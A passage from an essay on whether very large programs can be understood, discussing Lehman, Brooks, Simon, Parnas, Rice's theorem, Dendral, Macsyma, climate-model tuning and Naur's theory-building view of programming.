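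An exponential trend of this kind can't last, because a release cannot affect more modules than the system has. But it can reach that limit quickly. Suppose a system has 1,000 modules and gains 100 with each release, while the number affected starts at 100 and rises by 30% each time. By the twelfth release after the start, the trend would put the number affected at about 2,330, but the system would have only 2,200 modules, so programmers would have to modify every module to make any change.

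Lehman's second law generalises from such histories. As Rickard's *Laws of Software Evolution* words it, an evolving program's complexity increases "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it". Because of that exception, the law can't support the claim that great size makes a system incomprehensible. A large old program need not become incomprehensible if someone will pay for the work of holding its complexity down. Lehman (1980) wrote that the evolution of programs is clearly not a natural process under immutable laws, since programs change only when people change them.

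Programmers often have little reason to do the work that reduces complexity. In *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, Lehman (1980) traced the pressure for change to the environment in which people use a program, and concluded that maintenance never ends. Customers ask for new functions, but they rarely ask for a tidier arrangement of the old ones. Rosenberg adds that most commercial projects reward programmers for getting a system running soon and treat careful design and full documentation as a luxury. So the second law may predict fairly well what will happen to most large programs, even though that outcome is not inevitable.

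OS/360 had troubles besides age and patching. Fred Brooks, who had managed its development, writes in the preface to *The Mythical Man-Month* that its flaws pervaded the control program in particular, as distinct from the compilers, and that most of them dated from the original design of 1964–65. The compilers were part of the same huge product and came from the same company. The flaws may have been concentrated in the control program because it has to deal with every other program on the machine, while a compiler's job is fairly self-contained.

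### Complexity that no tool removes

A decade later, Brooks (1986) argued in *No Silver Bullet* that much of the difficulty of software is inherent. He separates accidental difficulties, which come from clumsy tools, from essential ones, which would remain if the tools were perfect. Programming in machine code was an accidental difficulty that high-level languages removed. He credits these languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity and with making programs easier to comprehend. The essential difficulty lies in a mass of interlocking concepts, which he thinks will always be hard to design and test.

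One of Brooks's premises is that a program contains almost no repetition. A tower has hundreds of identical windows, but when two parts of a program are alike, programmers merge them into one subroutine. A bigger program therefore has more distinct parts, and Brooks says its complexity grows much faster than its length. This conclusion also depends on his premise that the parts of a program usually interact. Differences alone wouldn't be enough, since no two entries in a dictionary are alike, but a dictionary twice as long takes only twice as long to read.

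Brooks also denies that simplified models work for software as they did for physics. Physicists could ignore friction or the shape of a planet because these details were not essential to what they wanted to explain. He says complexity is essential to software, so a description that leaves it out often leaves out the essence of the system. But what counts as essential depends on the question. A description of the airline's booking system that omits ticket printing can't explain a smudged ticket, but it may fully explain why six seats are not for sale. Brooks's warning applies more strongly to someone who has to guarantee that nothing in the system will go wrong, because the fault may lie in whatever the description omits.

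Brooks also describes what he calls arbitrary complexity. Physicists have faith that unifying principles exist, but software engineers must conform to rules and interfaces that different people designed at different times, often for no good reason. A payroll program that serves fifty tax authorities must contain fifty sets of rates, and no theory would let a programmer deduce one set from another. I think this is Brooks's best argument against expecting theory to shrink every program.

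Still, arbitrary rules aren't necessarily hard to understand. If each tax authority has its own row in a table, adding rows makes the program longer but not more tangled, and an accountant can check one row without looking at the others. The program becomes tangled when the rules refer to each other, as when an employee moves in June and each of two authorities lets him deduct what he owes the other.

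Brooks's remaining worry is that software has no equivalent of a building's floor plan. A program has several structures at once, including the order in which its parts run, the movement of data between them and the dependence of one part on another. Each can be drawn as a diagram of boxes and arrows, but the arrows usually cross. Brooks mentions that one way to gain control over these structures is to cut links until at least one of the diagrams becomes a hierarchy. He predicts in the essay that no single invention will make software ten times better within a decade, but he does not claim that large programs are impossible to understand.

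### Counting the interactions

Simple arithmetic shows how much there is to gain from cutting links. If a program has 1,000 parts and any part may affect any other, the number of pairs to consider is 1,000 × 999 / 2, or 499,500. Now put the parts into 100 groups of ten, put these groups into ten larger groups of ten, and treat the ten larger groups as the parts of the whole. Each set of ten has 45 pairs:

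| Level | Sets of ten | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Parts within a group | 100 | 4,500 |
| Groups within a larger group | 10 | 450 |
| Larger groups within the whole | 1 | 45 |
| Total | 111 | 4,995 |

That is a hundredth of the original number. The advantage increases with size, because nested grouping keeps the total just below five pairs per part. A million parts would have about 500 billion possible pairs without the grouping and about five million with it. If parts can interact in threes, grouping the 1,000 parts cuts the possible combinations from about 166 million to 13,320.

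The economist Herbert Simon used the same arrangement in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), in a parable about two watchmakers. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and when either stops to answer the telephone, whatever he hasn't finished falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger assembly, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses at most a few minutes' work. If the telephone rings on average once for every hundred parts added, Tempus finishes only about four watches in every 100,000 attempts, while Hora completes an assembly of ten about nine times out of ten.

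The arithmetic assumes that an analyst can treat a whole group as one thing when studying its effect on another. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them, so that it roughly meets this condition. His example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Heat evens out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms, so predicting how the rooms will warm each other over a day requires only each room's average temperature, not every cubicle's.

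Simon remarked that if important systems exist that are complex without being hierarchic, they may largely escape our observation and understanding. His reply to the size claim therefore covers only hierarchic systems, and programmers have to make their programs hierarchic for it to apply.

Dividing a program into pieces isn't enough to make it comprehensible. David Parnas showed this in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) with a program that makes an index of titles. The index is alphabetical and lists each title once under every word in it. The obvious design gives each step, such as reading the titles, shifting the words, sorting and printing, its own piece of code. Every piece then relies on how the titles are laid out in memory, so a programmer who changes the layout must change them all.

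In Parnas's alternative, only one module contains the details of storage, and the rest get words and letters by calling it through a stated interface. The same change then affects a single module. Parnas called this principle information hiding. Both designs do the same work and have about the same number of pieces, so size does not explain the difference in how far a change spreads. If a single module in the pension office's system had supplied the starting date to both the payments and the tax calculation, one programmer would have corrected it in one place.

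In his lecture *The Humble Programmer* (1972), Edsger Dijkstra rejected the supposed law that the effort of understanding a program must grow with the square of its length. He thought that, with suitable abstraction, the effort need grow only in proportion to length. For example, a program with twenty either-or decisions in a row has 2²⁰ possible routes, which is more than a million. But if each decision, whichever way it goes, leaves the data in a condition that the programmer has stated, a reader can check the decisions one at a time. That requires checking forty cases, and a twenty-first decision adds two more.

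But someone has to state these conditions and make sure they hold, and Cherniak doubted that programmers could do so with full rigour on any large scale. He cites Parnas's remark that the programs for which he had seen complete proofs of correctness were all well under 500 lines. He also cites David Gries, who wrote a textbook in Dijkstra's tradition and admitted that people had applied the method only to programs of a page or two. Dijkstra had described how a large program could remain understandable, but by the 1980s his critics could fairly ask for an example.

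However, there is evidence that a less rigorous version of the same idea works on real programs. In 1998 Netscape published the source code of its web browser under the name Mozilla, and later that year programmers redesigned it to make it more modular. In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006) compared the versions before and after the redesign with each other and with Linux. For each program, they listed all the source files along both sides of a table and marked every case where one file used another. They then calculated the share of files that a change to an average file could affect, directly or through other files.

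In the first version of Mozilla, such a change could affect about 17% of the files, compared with about 6% in a version of Linux with nearly the same number of files. After the redesign, Mozilla's share fell to less than 3%. For a program of about 1,700 files, that is a drop from nearly 300 files to fewer than 50.

The study measured how far a change could spread, not how well anyone understood the browser. It would also miss the dependency between two files that never use each other but assume the same date format. Still, it is about as direct a test of the size claim as one could expect. Two programs of similar size differed by a factor of three in how far changes could spread, and one of them improved sixfold within a year without becoming a small program.

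### Rice's theorem

Mathematical logic seems to pose a more absolute obstacle. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties that depend on what a program computes, not on how its text looks. He proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no automatic procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. For example, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it returns the square of whatever number is entered.

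The proof relies on Turing's result about the halting problem. Suppose we had a perfect checker for squaring, and wanted to know whether some program P stops when given 7. We could write a new program, Q, that takes a number, runs P on 7, discards the result and then returns the square of the number it was given. Q squares every number if P stops, and never returns anything if P runs forever. So we could find out whether P stops by using the checker on Q. But no procedure can determine this for every P, so the checker cannot exist. The same argument works for any other property, provided that programs that never return anything lack it. If they have it, we apply the argument to the opposite property.

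The theorem does not show that large programs are incomprehensible, partly because it has little to do with size. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so a finite list of correct answers exists for them, even if nobody can produce it. The program Q is also barely longer than P.

More importantly, the theorem, like Turing's, rules out only a method that works for *every* program, and a programmer needs an argument only for the one at hand. Mathematicians likewise prove theorems even though, as Cherniak mentions, Church's theorem establishes that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a statement of ordinary formal logic follows from given premises.

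Some programs do have behaviour that we can't prove, but they don't support the argument, because we can understand a program without being able to prove everything about it. One example is a program that derives one consequence after another from the standard axioms of set theory and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, it runs forever, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove from those axioms that it will. Yet the program is fairly short, and anyone who knows some logic can explain what it does, what would make it stop, and why hardly anybody expects it to.

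In practice, programmers also avoid most of these difficulties by choosing what code to write. Someone who needs a guarantee that a program will finish can use only loops that obviously end.

### A program for a whole mind

Cherniak's article contains the most careful argument that a particular huge program would be incomprehensible to us. He imagines a program that reproduces all of a human mind, and first estimates its size. He allows about 100,000 items each for words and concepts, general facts, and goals. To these he adds personal memories. Someone who stores one memory every waking minute for seventy years, sleeps a third of that time and forgets nine-tenths of the memories keeps more than two million. With items for perception and movement, the total is about three million. He admits that this estimate is rough, perhaps within a couple of orders of magnitude, but it leads him to think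 the mind's program would be at least a hundred times as large as the missile-defence software.

Besides great size, he expects the program to have a holistic structure, in which a change to one belief, and therefore a fault, can affect many others. He also expects it to use shortcuts that are sometimes wrong, because exact reasoning would take too much computation. As an example, he considers checking a set of beliefs for consistency by trying every combination of true and false. Even a computer that tested each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton could not finish checking 138 independent beliefs in twenty billion years, his figure for the age of the universe.

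That calculation measures the work of checking everything, which people rarely attempt. If each of the 138 beliefs is that a different seat is free, anyone can see at once that they are consistent. Cherniak could reply that a mind must also handle beliefs that are less neatly separate, and he would be right that it then needs shortcuts.

The shortcuts are also harder to check than exact procedures, for which we know what a correct answer is. We can only ask whether a shortcut is right often enough in the cases that matter, and to answer that we must know which cases will arise and how much people care about each. Cherniak doubts that anyone could specify this for a whole mind. He also suspects that the mind is a mass of kludges, though he treats this as an open empirical question. He concludes that we could not fully understand or check such a program in practice, and he calls the possibility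 of understanding it in principle "cold comfort".

One of Cherniak's own observations weakens his argument. People keep their beliefs in compartments and do not draw every conclusion that follows from them, so a contradiction in one place doesn't undermine the rest of their beliefs. Cherniak describes this as a useful quarantine on errors, but it also means minds may be more nearly decomposable than his talk of holism suggests. He accepts that people could make out some of the overall plan, and that any small part that can be cleanly isolated should be manageable.

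Although he is the writer who argued hardest for an incomprehensible program, he also says that his conclusion doesn't extend to all very large programs, only to those with the unwieldy structure of a mind. In a footnote he adds that the incomprehensibility Weizenbaum described seems to have a different and avoidable cause, slovenly programming.

Size multiplies the consequences of unplanned interactions. Suppose that one pair of parts in every thousand has a hidden connection, such as both correcting the same date. A program of ten parts has 45 pairs and probably no hidden connections. A program of 100 parts has about five, and its programmers may come to know them all. A program of 1,000 parts has about 500, scattered among half a million pairs, and few teams could find them before the next round of changes. If its designers had confined interactions to the nested groups of ten, the 1,000-part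 program would also have about five hidden connections.

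## Is a good theory of the problem enough to understand the program?

The sufficiency claim is most likely to hold for programs based on a theory of their subject that hardly anyone disputes. Such a domain theory is about the problem, not the program. Calculus is the domain theory of a program that integrates, and mathematicians had it centuries before anyone wrote such a program. Weizenbaum's two good examples, Dendral and Mathlab, both had a domain theory, but Dendral's was less settled.

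### How Dendral identified molecules

Researchers at Stanford began work on Dendral in 1965 to help chemists identify a compound from its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks many of the molecules in a sample by firing electrons at them, then records the mass of each kind of charged piece and how common it is. The chemist usually knows which atoms the molecule contains but not how they fit together.

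Dendral generated candidate molecules, predicted a spectrum for each, and ranked them by how well the predicted spectrum matched the measured one. It generated the candidates using the number of bonds each kind of atom can form, which is four for carbon, two for oxygen and one for hydrogen. It predicted the spectra using rules about which bonds usually break.

Two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen, for example, can form only two molecules. In ethanol, the carbons bond to each other and the oxygen sits at one end. In dimethyl ether, the oxygen sits between the carbons. A carbon atom weighs 12 units, a hydrogen 1 and an oxygen 16, so both molecules weigh 46. Ethanol tends to break between its carbons, which leaves a charged piece weighing 31. Dimethyl ether has no such bond and most often loses a single hydrogen, which leaves 45. If the tallest peak in the measured spectrum is at 31,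 Dendral should rank ethanol first. Larger molecules have far more candidates (366,319 for twenty carbons and 42 hydrogens), so Dendral also used the measured spectrum at the start to rule out whole families.

The part of this theory that lists candidates is mathematical, so a chemist can prove that a list is complete. The rules about breaking bonds are generalisations from known compounds and have exceptions. A chemist who rejected Dendral's answer might therefore have a genuine disagreement with one of its rules, the kind Weizenbaum had in mind. But if ethanol were missing from the list, the chemist could use chemistry only to show that it belonged there, not to explain why the program had left it out.

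### How Macsyma integrated

Macsyma, which Weizenbaum calls Mathlab after an earlier program, first tried quick heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but can fail. For the integral of 2x cos(x²), one heuristic checks whether one factor is the derivative of something inside the other. Since 2x is the derivative of x², the integral is sin(x²). Other heuristics compare the problem with familiar forms and try a suitable substitution.

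If the heuristics failed, Macsyma turned to a procedure that the mathematician Robert Risch published in 1969. For a large class of functions, the procedure either finds a formula for the integral or proves that no formula made of ordinary functions exists. It relies on a nineteenth-century theorem by Joseph Liouville that limits the form an answer can take. For e^(−x²), the answer would have to be R·e^(−x²), where R is one polynomial divided by another. The derivative of this expression is (R′ − 2xR)·e^(−x²), so R would have to satisfy

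R′ − 2xR = 1.

If R is a polynomial whose highest power is xⁿ, then 2xR contains a term in xⁿ⁺¹, which nothing in R′ can cancel. If R has a denominator that becomes zero at some real or complex point, R′ grows faster than 2xR near that point, so 2xR can't cancel it. Therefore no such R exists, and so the formula doesn't exist either.

Calculus justifies each heuristic where it applies, but doesn't determine which one a program should try first or when the program should give up. The programmers decided both from experience. A program may also contain only part of the theory. Maxima, a free descendant of Macsyma, leaves out the part of Risch's procedure that deals with roots, so a user who gets no answer to a problem with roots can't conclude that no answer exists.

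A user can still check any formula Macsyma returns by differentiating it, whichever method produced it. This is why Rosenberg thinks people can cope with the program's size. She writes that they give up local understanding of its details but keep a more global understanding of its goals and how it achieves them. She also says they overcome the complexity by understanding the problem more than the program. She is right, but this makes the achievement smaller than it sounds, because much of what these users understand is integration, which they could have learned before Macsyma existed.

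### A wrong integral

Suppose a program of this kind contains a rule that simplifies √(x²) to x. The rule works for positive numbers, but the square root sign means the non-negative root, so for x = −3 the rule gives −3 when the answer is 3. A user asks for the integral of √(x²) from −1 to 1. The program replaces the expression with x, integrates this to x²/2, and subtracts the value at −1 from the value at 1, which gives ½ − ½ = 0.

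The correct answer is 1. For real numbers, √(x²) is |x|, the size of x without its sign, and the area under its graph is made up of two triangles, each with an area of ½. A user could reject the zero without working this out, because a function that is positive everywhere except at a single point can't have an integral of zero.

But several different faults would produce the same zero. The program might simplify √(x²) correctly to |x| and then use a table that wrongly gives the integral of |x| as x²/2, when it should be x|x|/2. Or it might have a shortcut that returns zero when the two halves of a graph cancel, which a programmer wrongly applied to graphs whose halves are equal. Calculus shows that zero is wrong in each case. To find the cause, a programmer could ask the program to simplify √(x²) on its own, or change the upper limit from 1 to 2, which would expose the bad table but not the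 bad shortcut. Choosing these experiments takes some idea of how the program divides up its work.

If a programmer repairs the rule by making it give |x|, the program may stop solving problems in which x is a length and can't be negative. It used to cancel √(x²)/x to 1, and now it gets stuck at |x|/x. If x may be a complex number, the new rule is also wrong. For x = i, the usual value of √(x²) is i, while |x| is 1. The programmer therefore has to find out what x stands for everywhere the program uses the rule.

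Weizenbaum claimed that a user who rejects a program's result must be disputing a theory, except when the program has an error. Hardly anyone disputes calculus, so nearly every justified complaint about Macsyma's results falls under that exception. The claim fits Dendral better, because chemists had more reason to dispute its rules. Oddly, this means the claim fits better where the theory is weaker, since a wrong answer is more likely to come from the code when the theory is strong.

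### The climate model

Climate models are a harder case, because experts disagree about whether anyone can understand them, even though the models rest on well-established physics. A global climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into boxes and calculates how air, water and heat move between them. Its dynamical core solves the equations of fluid motion and heat. In *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, Lenhard (2016) says climate scientists more or less agree about this part. But a box may be 80 kilometres across, and most clouds are much smaller. Modelers therefore add parameterizations, which are simplified sub-models that estimate the combined effect of what happens inside a box. Climate scientists call these sub-models "the physics", although established theory determines them less than it does any other part of the model.

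Lenhard gives the example of moisture. Modelers use a number to control how much moisture the air takes up, rather than following water molecules into the air, and they adjust, or "tune", this number until the model matches known observations. A cloud scheme typically has more than two dozen such numbers, and most have no clear physical meaning, so modelers can't look up the right values. They judge each value by the behaviour of the whole model, such as the rainfall in some region, while holding the other numbers fixed.

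This kind of tuning lets errors offset one another. Suppose one scheme makes the planet lose 5 watts per square metre too much and another makes it lose 5 watts too little. The total is right, so the model reproduces the observed temperature. If a physicist then replaces the first scheme with a perfect one, the model becomes too warm, which looks like evidence against the new scheme.

The best-known argument from these facts comes from Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*. They conclude that analytic understanding of complex climate models is "either extremely difficult or even impossible". O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their reasoning in order to criticise it. By analytic understanding they mean the ability to identify how far each sub-model contributes to the successes and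 failures of the whole. They give three reasons why modelers lack it:

- Modularity is "fuzzy". The sub-models affect one another throughout a run, so the output comes from their interaction and not from adding up separate results. Modelers also develop and test each new sub-model against the ones already in place.
- Modelers use kludges, and choose each one to suit the model as it stands at the time.
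- Earlier choices become entrenched, because later parts depend on them. This can happen even to a kludge that nobody would choose again.

As a result, they say, comparing the model with observations tests the whole model and cannot show which part is responsible for a match or mismatch.

Simon's near-decomposability was supposed to prevent this. Hora could check an assembly of ten parts before joining it to the others, but a modeler can't fully check a parameterization on its own if its numbers make sense only inside a particular model. Parnas's information hiding wouldn't help much either, because someone may have chosen a number in one sub-model to offset an error in another, even if the two exchange data through a tidy interface and neither contains any detail of the other's code.

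### Tracing errors to components

If Lenhard and Winsberg are right that analytic understanding is impossible, climate models are a counterexample to the claim that a good theory of the problem is enough to understand the program. O'Loughlin replies that climate scientists regularly trace errors to components, and that Lenhard and Winsberg admit scientists have tracked down some. He also questions their evidence, which comes from projects that compared many models with one another. The first large one, begun in 1989, involved 31 modeling groups. Their models differed in many ways at once, and the knowledge of how each group had tuned its model mostly stayed with that group. Scientists could fail to explain why 31 models disagree even if some of them understood an individual model.

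One of his examples comes from that same project. Gleckler and colleagues (1995) used the output of 15 models of the atmosphere to calculate how much heat the oceans would have to carry. In some models, heat flowed the wrong way, north, across much of the southern hemisphere. The researchers suspected the clouds because they already knew that models differed in how their clouds affected sunlight and heat. When they replaced the models' cloud effects with observed ones and repeated the calculation, the heat flowed the right way. The test pointed to clouds in general but did not identify a particular scheme or line of code.

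Experts' first suspicions can also be wrong. Sengupta and Boyle (1997) compared four models that had started from the same code, three of which still shared a scheme for rising, cloud-forming air. Those three did not make similar errors, although one might have expected them to because of the shared scheme. Differences in how the models represented land and radiation seemed to matter more.

More recent cases look like ordinary debugging. Scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States found that their model became too warm when they gave it new emissions data. According to O'Loughlin, they ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations before they identified the cloud production components as the main cause. They all knew the relevant physics, but they still needed those runs to find the cause.

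Another group of errors concerned climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Fixing high ECS models* (2022) reports that several of the models compared for the latest assessment by the UN's climate panel gave values outside the consensus range. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how scientists explained the high sensitivity of one model, CESM2. Standard simulations did not reveal the problem, but the model became unstable when researchers simulated the last ice age. It behaved as expected when they went back to the earlier scheme for cloud droplets and ice, and scientists then found and corrected erroneous settings for particle concentrations.

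The CESM2 case partly supports both sides. The scientists traced the failure to a component, which refutes the strong claim that nobody can. But the model had passed its usual tests despite the error, as one would expect if modelers judge the parts by the behaviour of the whole. O'Loughlin and his co-authors accept that modularity is fuzzy and say that understanding of components comes in degrees.

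Lenhard and Winsberg's remaining demand is that modelers know *how far* each part contributes, and O'Loughlin finds it unclear what would satisfy this. Suppose a new cloud scheme alone raises a model's warming by 0.2 degrees, new emissions data alone raise it by 0.3, and the two together raise it by 2. The cloud scheme's share is 0.2 degrees if the modelers add it first and 1.7 if they add it second. Even someone who knew every fact about the model couldn't name one true share, so failing to meet the demand doesn't show that modelers are ignorant of anything. A better question is whether they can find out what a given change will do. They often can, though it takes many runs.

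### Trained components

Some climate models now include neural networks. According to the review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), these hybrid models usually keep the dynamical core and use trained components for selected processes. This probably makes the models harder to understand, because nobody can tell from a list of parameters why a cloud behaves as it does. The effect on Lenhard and Winsberg's argument is more complicated, because training can replace some of the tuning.

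Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, trained a network to replace the scheme for cloud droplets, ice, rain and snow in the ICON climate model. The network takes the pressure, temperature and amounts of six forms of water in a grid box, and returns how fast the temperature and each form of water are changing. Its training data came from twelve days of a detailed simulation with boxes 5 kilometres across, although the climate model uses boxes 80 kilometres across.

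The network removes two parameters that modelers used to tune, which leaves them less room to offset one error with another. Training also fitted the network's own parameters to the cloud process rather than to the global climate, so to that extent the network avoids the problem Lenhard describes. But the target values in the training data came from a conventional cloud scheme in the detailed simulation, so the network may have inherited that scheme's faults.

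An earlier version had performed well in isolation on test data, but Sarauer and colleagues had to add physical constraints, such as a ban on negative amounts of water, and repeatedly test and adjust the combined model before it ran reliably. It then simulated ten years and reproduced the observed climate about as well as the conventional scheme did, but did not yet reduce the model's long-term errors.

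Other hybrid models reintroduce tuning. For a version of ICON's atmosphere, researchers used machine learning to find equations for one process. The 2026 review reports that this helped only if they recalibrated the learned scheme together with the existing ones. In *Beyond the Training Data* (2025), a trained scheme for rising air estimates its own error, and the model relies more on a conventional scheme when that estimate is high. The researchers can adjust the mixture to fit observations, so modelers are again choosing numbers based on how the whole model behaves.

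Trained schemes also vary in a way that physics doesn't explain. Training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce a network that behaves differently once it is part of a climate model. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025), which reports on a public competition to build such networks, concludes that this variation is "still best described as emergent properties". Some other errors appeared regardless of the starting numbers or the network's design, and the study suggests that researchers work on those first.

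Still, a domain theory can sometimes lead straight to the faulty part of a trained system. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe a trained weather model that became unstable in forecasts of ten days or more. Its developers suspected that the cause was a mathematical transform suited to a flat surface rather than a sphere, which creates problems at the poles. They replaced it with one made for spheres, and the model stayed stable for up to a year. The developers could use geometry to explain the failure because they knew which component represented the shape of the Earth.

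In another of their examples, researchers built layers into a network that force it to conserve energy and water. A network without these constraints was more accurate in the climate it had trained on, but the constrained one did better in a climate four degrees warmer. The researchers could explain why its outputs conserved energy, because they had added the layer responsible, even if they could not explain the rest of the network.

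### Checking an answer and changing the code

A domain theory is useful for judging whether an output is right and explaining why it should be, but more so for some programs than others. Anyone who knows calculus can check an integral from Macsyma by differentiating it. A chemist can test Dendral's answer by making the proposed compound and measuring its spectrum. Nobody can check a climate projection for the year 2100 against observations in time to be useful, so however good the physics is, people who rely on the projection also need reasons to trust the parts of the model that produced it.

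A good theory of the problem is therefore enough for people who only have to judge a program's results and have an independent way to do so. It isn't enough for anyone who has to explain why the code gave a wrong result or predict what a change will do. In the weather model, the developers could use geometry to explain the wrong result because they also knew which part of the program did the job that geometry describes, and that knowledge isn't part of geometry. Similarly, a physicist who joined the CESM2 team would know why cloud droplets reflect sunlight, but she would have to ask a colleague or run the model again to learn which other settings the team had chosen to fit the old droplet numbers.

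## Can the programmers' theory be written down and passed on?

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main thing programmers produce is the knowledge a newcomer has to get from colleagues. He called this knowledge a theory and considered the source code and documentation secondary to it. If he is right, a program loses something essential when its programmers leave, even if every file remains.

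### Ryle, and what a programmer with the theory can do

Naur took his idea of a theory from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who fishes or tells jokes well notices his mistakes and learns from other people, but he may have little to say about how he does it. Someone who also has a theory of fishing can explain what he does, answer questions about it and argue with other anglers. In this sense, people theorise even when they plan where to put the furniture.

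Ryle also argued that skill can't be reduced to rules. If doing something intelligently always meant following rules, people would need further rules for following those rules well, and so on without end. Naur adds, drawing on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, that to have Newton's theory of mechanics, a person must know that force equals mass times acceleration and must also see how this law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise other cases like them. Naur holds that nobody can state criteria for this similarity, any more than for the similarity of faces, tunes or the tastes of wines. He concludes that no set of rules could express a theory, even in principle.

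According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can relate the program to the world, justify each part of it and respond well when someone wants it changed. The programmer of the airline's booking system, for example, knows that the six unsold seats are for a late connecting flight. She can also explain that the program records them as a hold instead of lowering the seat count because the caterers rely on that count. If the airline then wants to keep two seats for crew travelling to their next job, she sees that this is the same sort of request and adds another hold. A programmer without the theory might lower the seat count by two, which would also keep the seats off sale but would leave two people on board without a meal.

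Naur says that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that produce the requested behaviour, but that only some fit the theory. The others are patches of the kind Weizenbaum and Lehman described.

Naur therefore speaks of programs as living and dying. A program lives as long as a team that has its theory controls the changes to it. It dies when that team breaks up, though it may go on producing useful results for years. People notice the death only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Newcomers can join a living program by working closely with people who have the theory, much as a music student works with a teacher. But Naur calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory of a dead program from its documentation alone. He advises throwing the old code away and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, which he thinks would cost no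 more and might cost less. He also wants employers to stop treating programmers as easily replaceable, and to give them permanent positions with the status of engineers or lawyers.

### The compiler and the monitoring system

Naur supports this with two cases. In one, a group he calls A had written a compiler that worked very well. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly larger version of the same language on a different computer, and decided to start from A's. Under a contract, A supplied the annotated source code, a good deal of written discussion of the design, and personal advice. B then proposed ways of adding the new features, and A reviewed the proposals. In several major instances, B proposed patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design, instead of using facilities that A had built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. A's members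 saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

Other programmers in B's organisation later took over the new compiler without A's guidance. About ten years on, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that additions of many different kinds had made it entirely ineffective.

The other case concerns a system for monitoring industrial production, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. The producer's programmers, who installed the system and traced its faults, had worked on it full time for several years, since it was being designed. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and they couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Other groups of programmers ran the individual installations. They had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's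 staff, but regularly ran into problems that the producer's programmers solved easily.

These are two anecdotes, and Naur doesn't say which he witnessed and which he heard from others. He complains in the same paper that nobody had properly tested programming methods in controlled experiments, but his own cases have no comparison group either. He says group B was highly motivated, but not how experienced its members were or how long they spent reading.

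The cases also fail to establish Naur's conclusion because neither clearly involves knowledge that its owners had been unable to write down. The facilities that B overlooked were in the documentation, and Naur traces the operators' difficulties to inadequate understanding of documents they already had. The cases show that competent people can read an accurate account of a design and still fail to see when it applies. We would expect this from Naur's argument about similarity, but also from the ordinary observation that people skim long documents.

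### Writing the theory down

Naur calls revival from documentation strictly impossible, then immediately warns that revival is costly at best, and that the new theory may differ from the original and may not quite match the code. He seems to mean that a new team can't count on recovering the *same* theory. That is plausible, but it matters less than it sounds, because the airline only needs someone who can reserve seats for the crew without disrupting the meals, and a different theory might serve just as well.

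Ryle's regress has a similar limit. It shows that a text is useless to a reader with no relevant abilities, but it doesn't show that a capable reader has to meet the author. Newton died in 1727, and students still learn to apply his law to new cases, largely by working through the many examples in textbooks.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth has probably made the most determined attempt to write down a program's theory. His essay *Literate Programming* (1984) proposed that programmers write a program as an explanation for human readers, in whatever order explains it best, with the code embedded in the text. One tool extracts the code for the compiler and another typesets the explanation. Knuth wrote his typesetting program TeX this way and published all of it as a book in 1986. Programmers elsewhere have since built extended versions of his code, including pdfTeX. This counts against Naur,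 though not decisively, because Knuth stayed available and kept correcting errors that readers reported, so TeX has never been dead in Naur's sense.

Recording design decisions takes less effort. Many teams keep short notes on what they decided, what prompted the decision and what they expect to follow from it. A note that a hold must not lower the seat count, because the caterers use that number, would stop a stranger from making the mistake about the crew. But somebody has to foresee that a reader will need the reason. The two programmers who patched the pension program would probably have thought their corrections too obvious to explain.

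In a 2011 reappraisal of Naur, Barn and Clark propose that developers state theories separately from the program, as sets of statements from which one can work out what is true or false of the system. A new team member could test his understanding by formulating a statement, checking whether it follows from the theory, and tracing it to the code. Barn and Clark quote James Moor, who argued in 1978 that nobody can get a program's theory simply by examining the program. Instructions are neither true nor false, so a reader has to interpret them, and different ways of grouping the same instructions can produce different theories. This supports Naur on source code, but it doesn't apply to documentation, where the makers can say which theory they had in mind. Barn and Clark didn't build a tool or try the proposal on a real project, so their paper doesn't show how much of a programmer's knowledge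 it would capture.

A theory of the kind they propose is closer to Weizenbaum's than to Naur's. Weizenbaum had in mind explicit theories like calculus, while Naur meant an ability that its owner shows by acting well and could never put fully into words. The two men therefore support different versions of the necessity claim. Suppose the programmers who wrote a patchwork program still work on it and can explain every repair. Weizenbaum would say the program has no theory, but Naur could say the programmers have one. If all of Macsyma's programmers left, Weizenbaum could still call Macsyma comprehensible, because calculus is in the textbooks, but Naur would have to call it dead.

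Naur's version may also be true by definition. He defines having the theory as being able to explain, justify and change the program, so nobody can do these things without it. But one can still test his claim that, to acquire the theory, people have to work alongside somebody who already has it.

### Projects that lost their developers

Open-source projects offer a rough test, because their code is public and their developers often leave. A project's truck factor is the smallest number of developers who would have to quit, or be hit by a truck, before the project was in serious trouble. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, estimated it for 1,932 popular GitHub projects. They defined the core developers as the smallest group who together were the main authors of at least half the files, and in 57% of the projects that group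 was one person.

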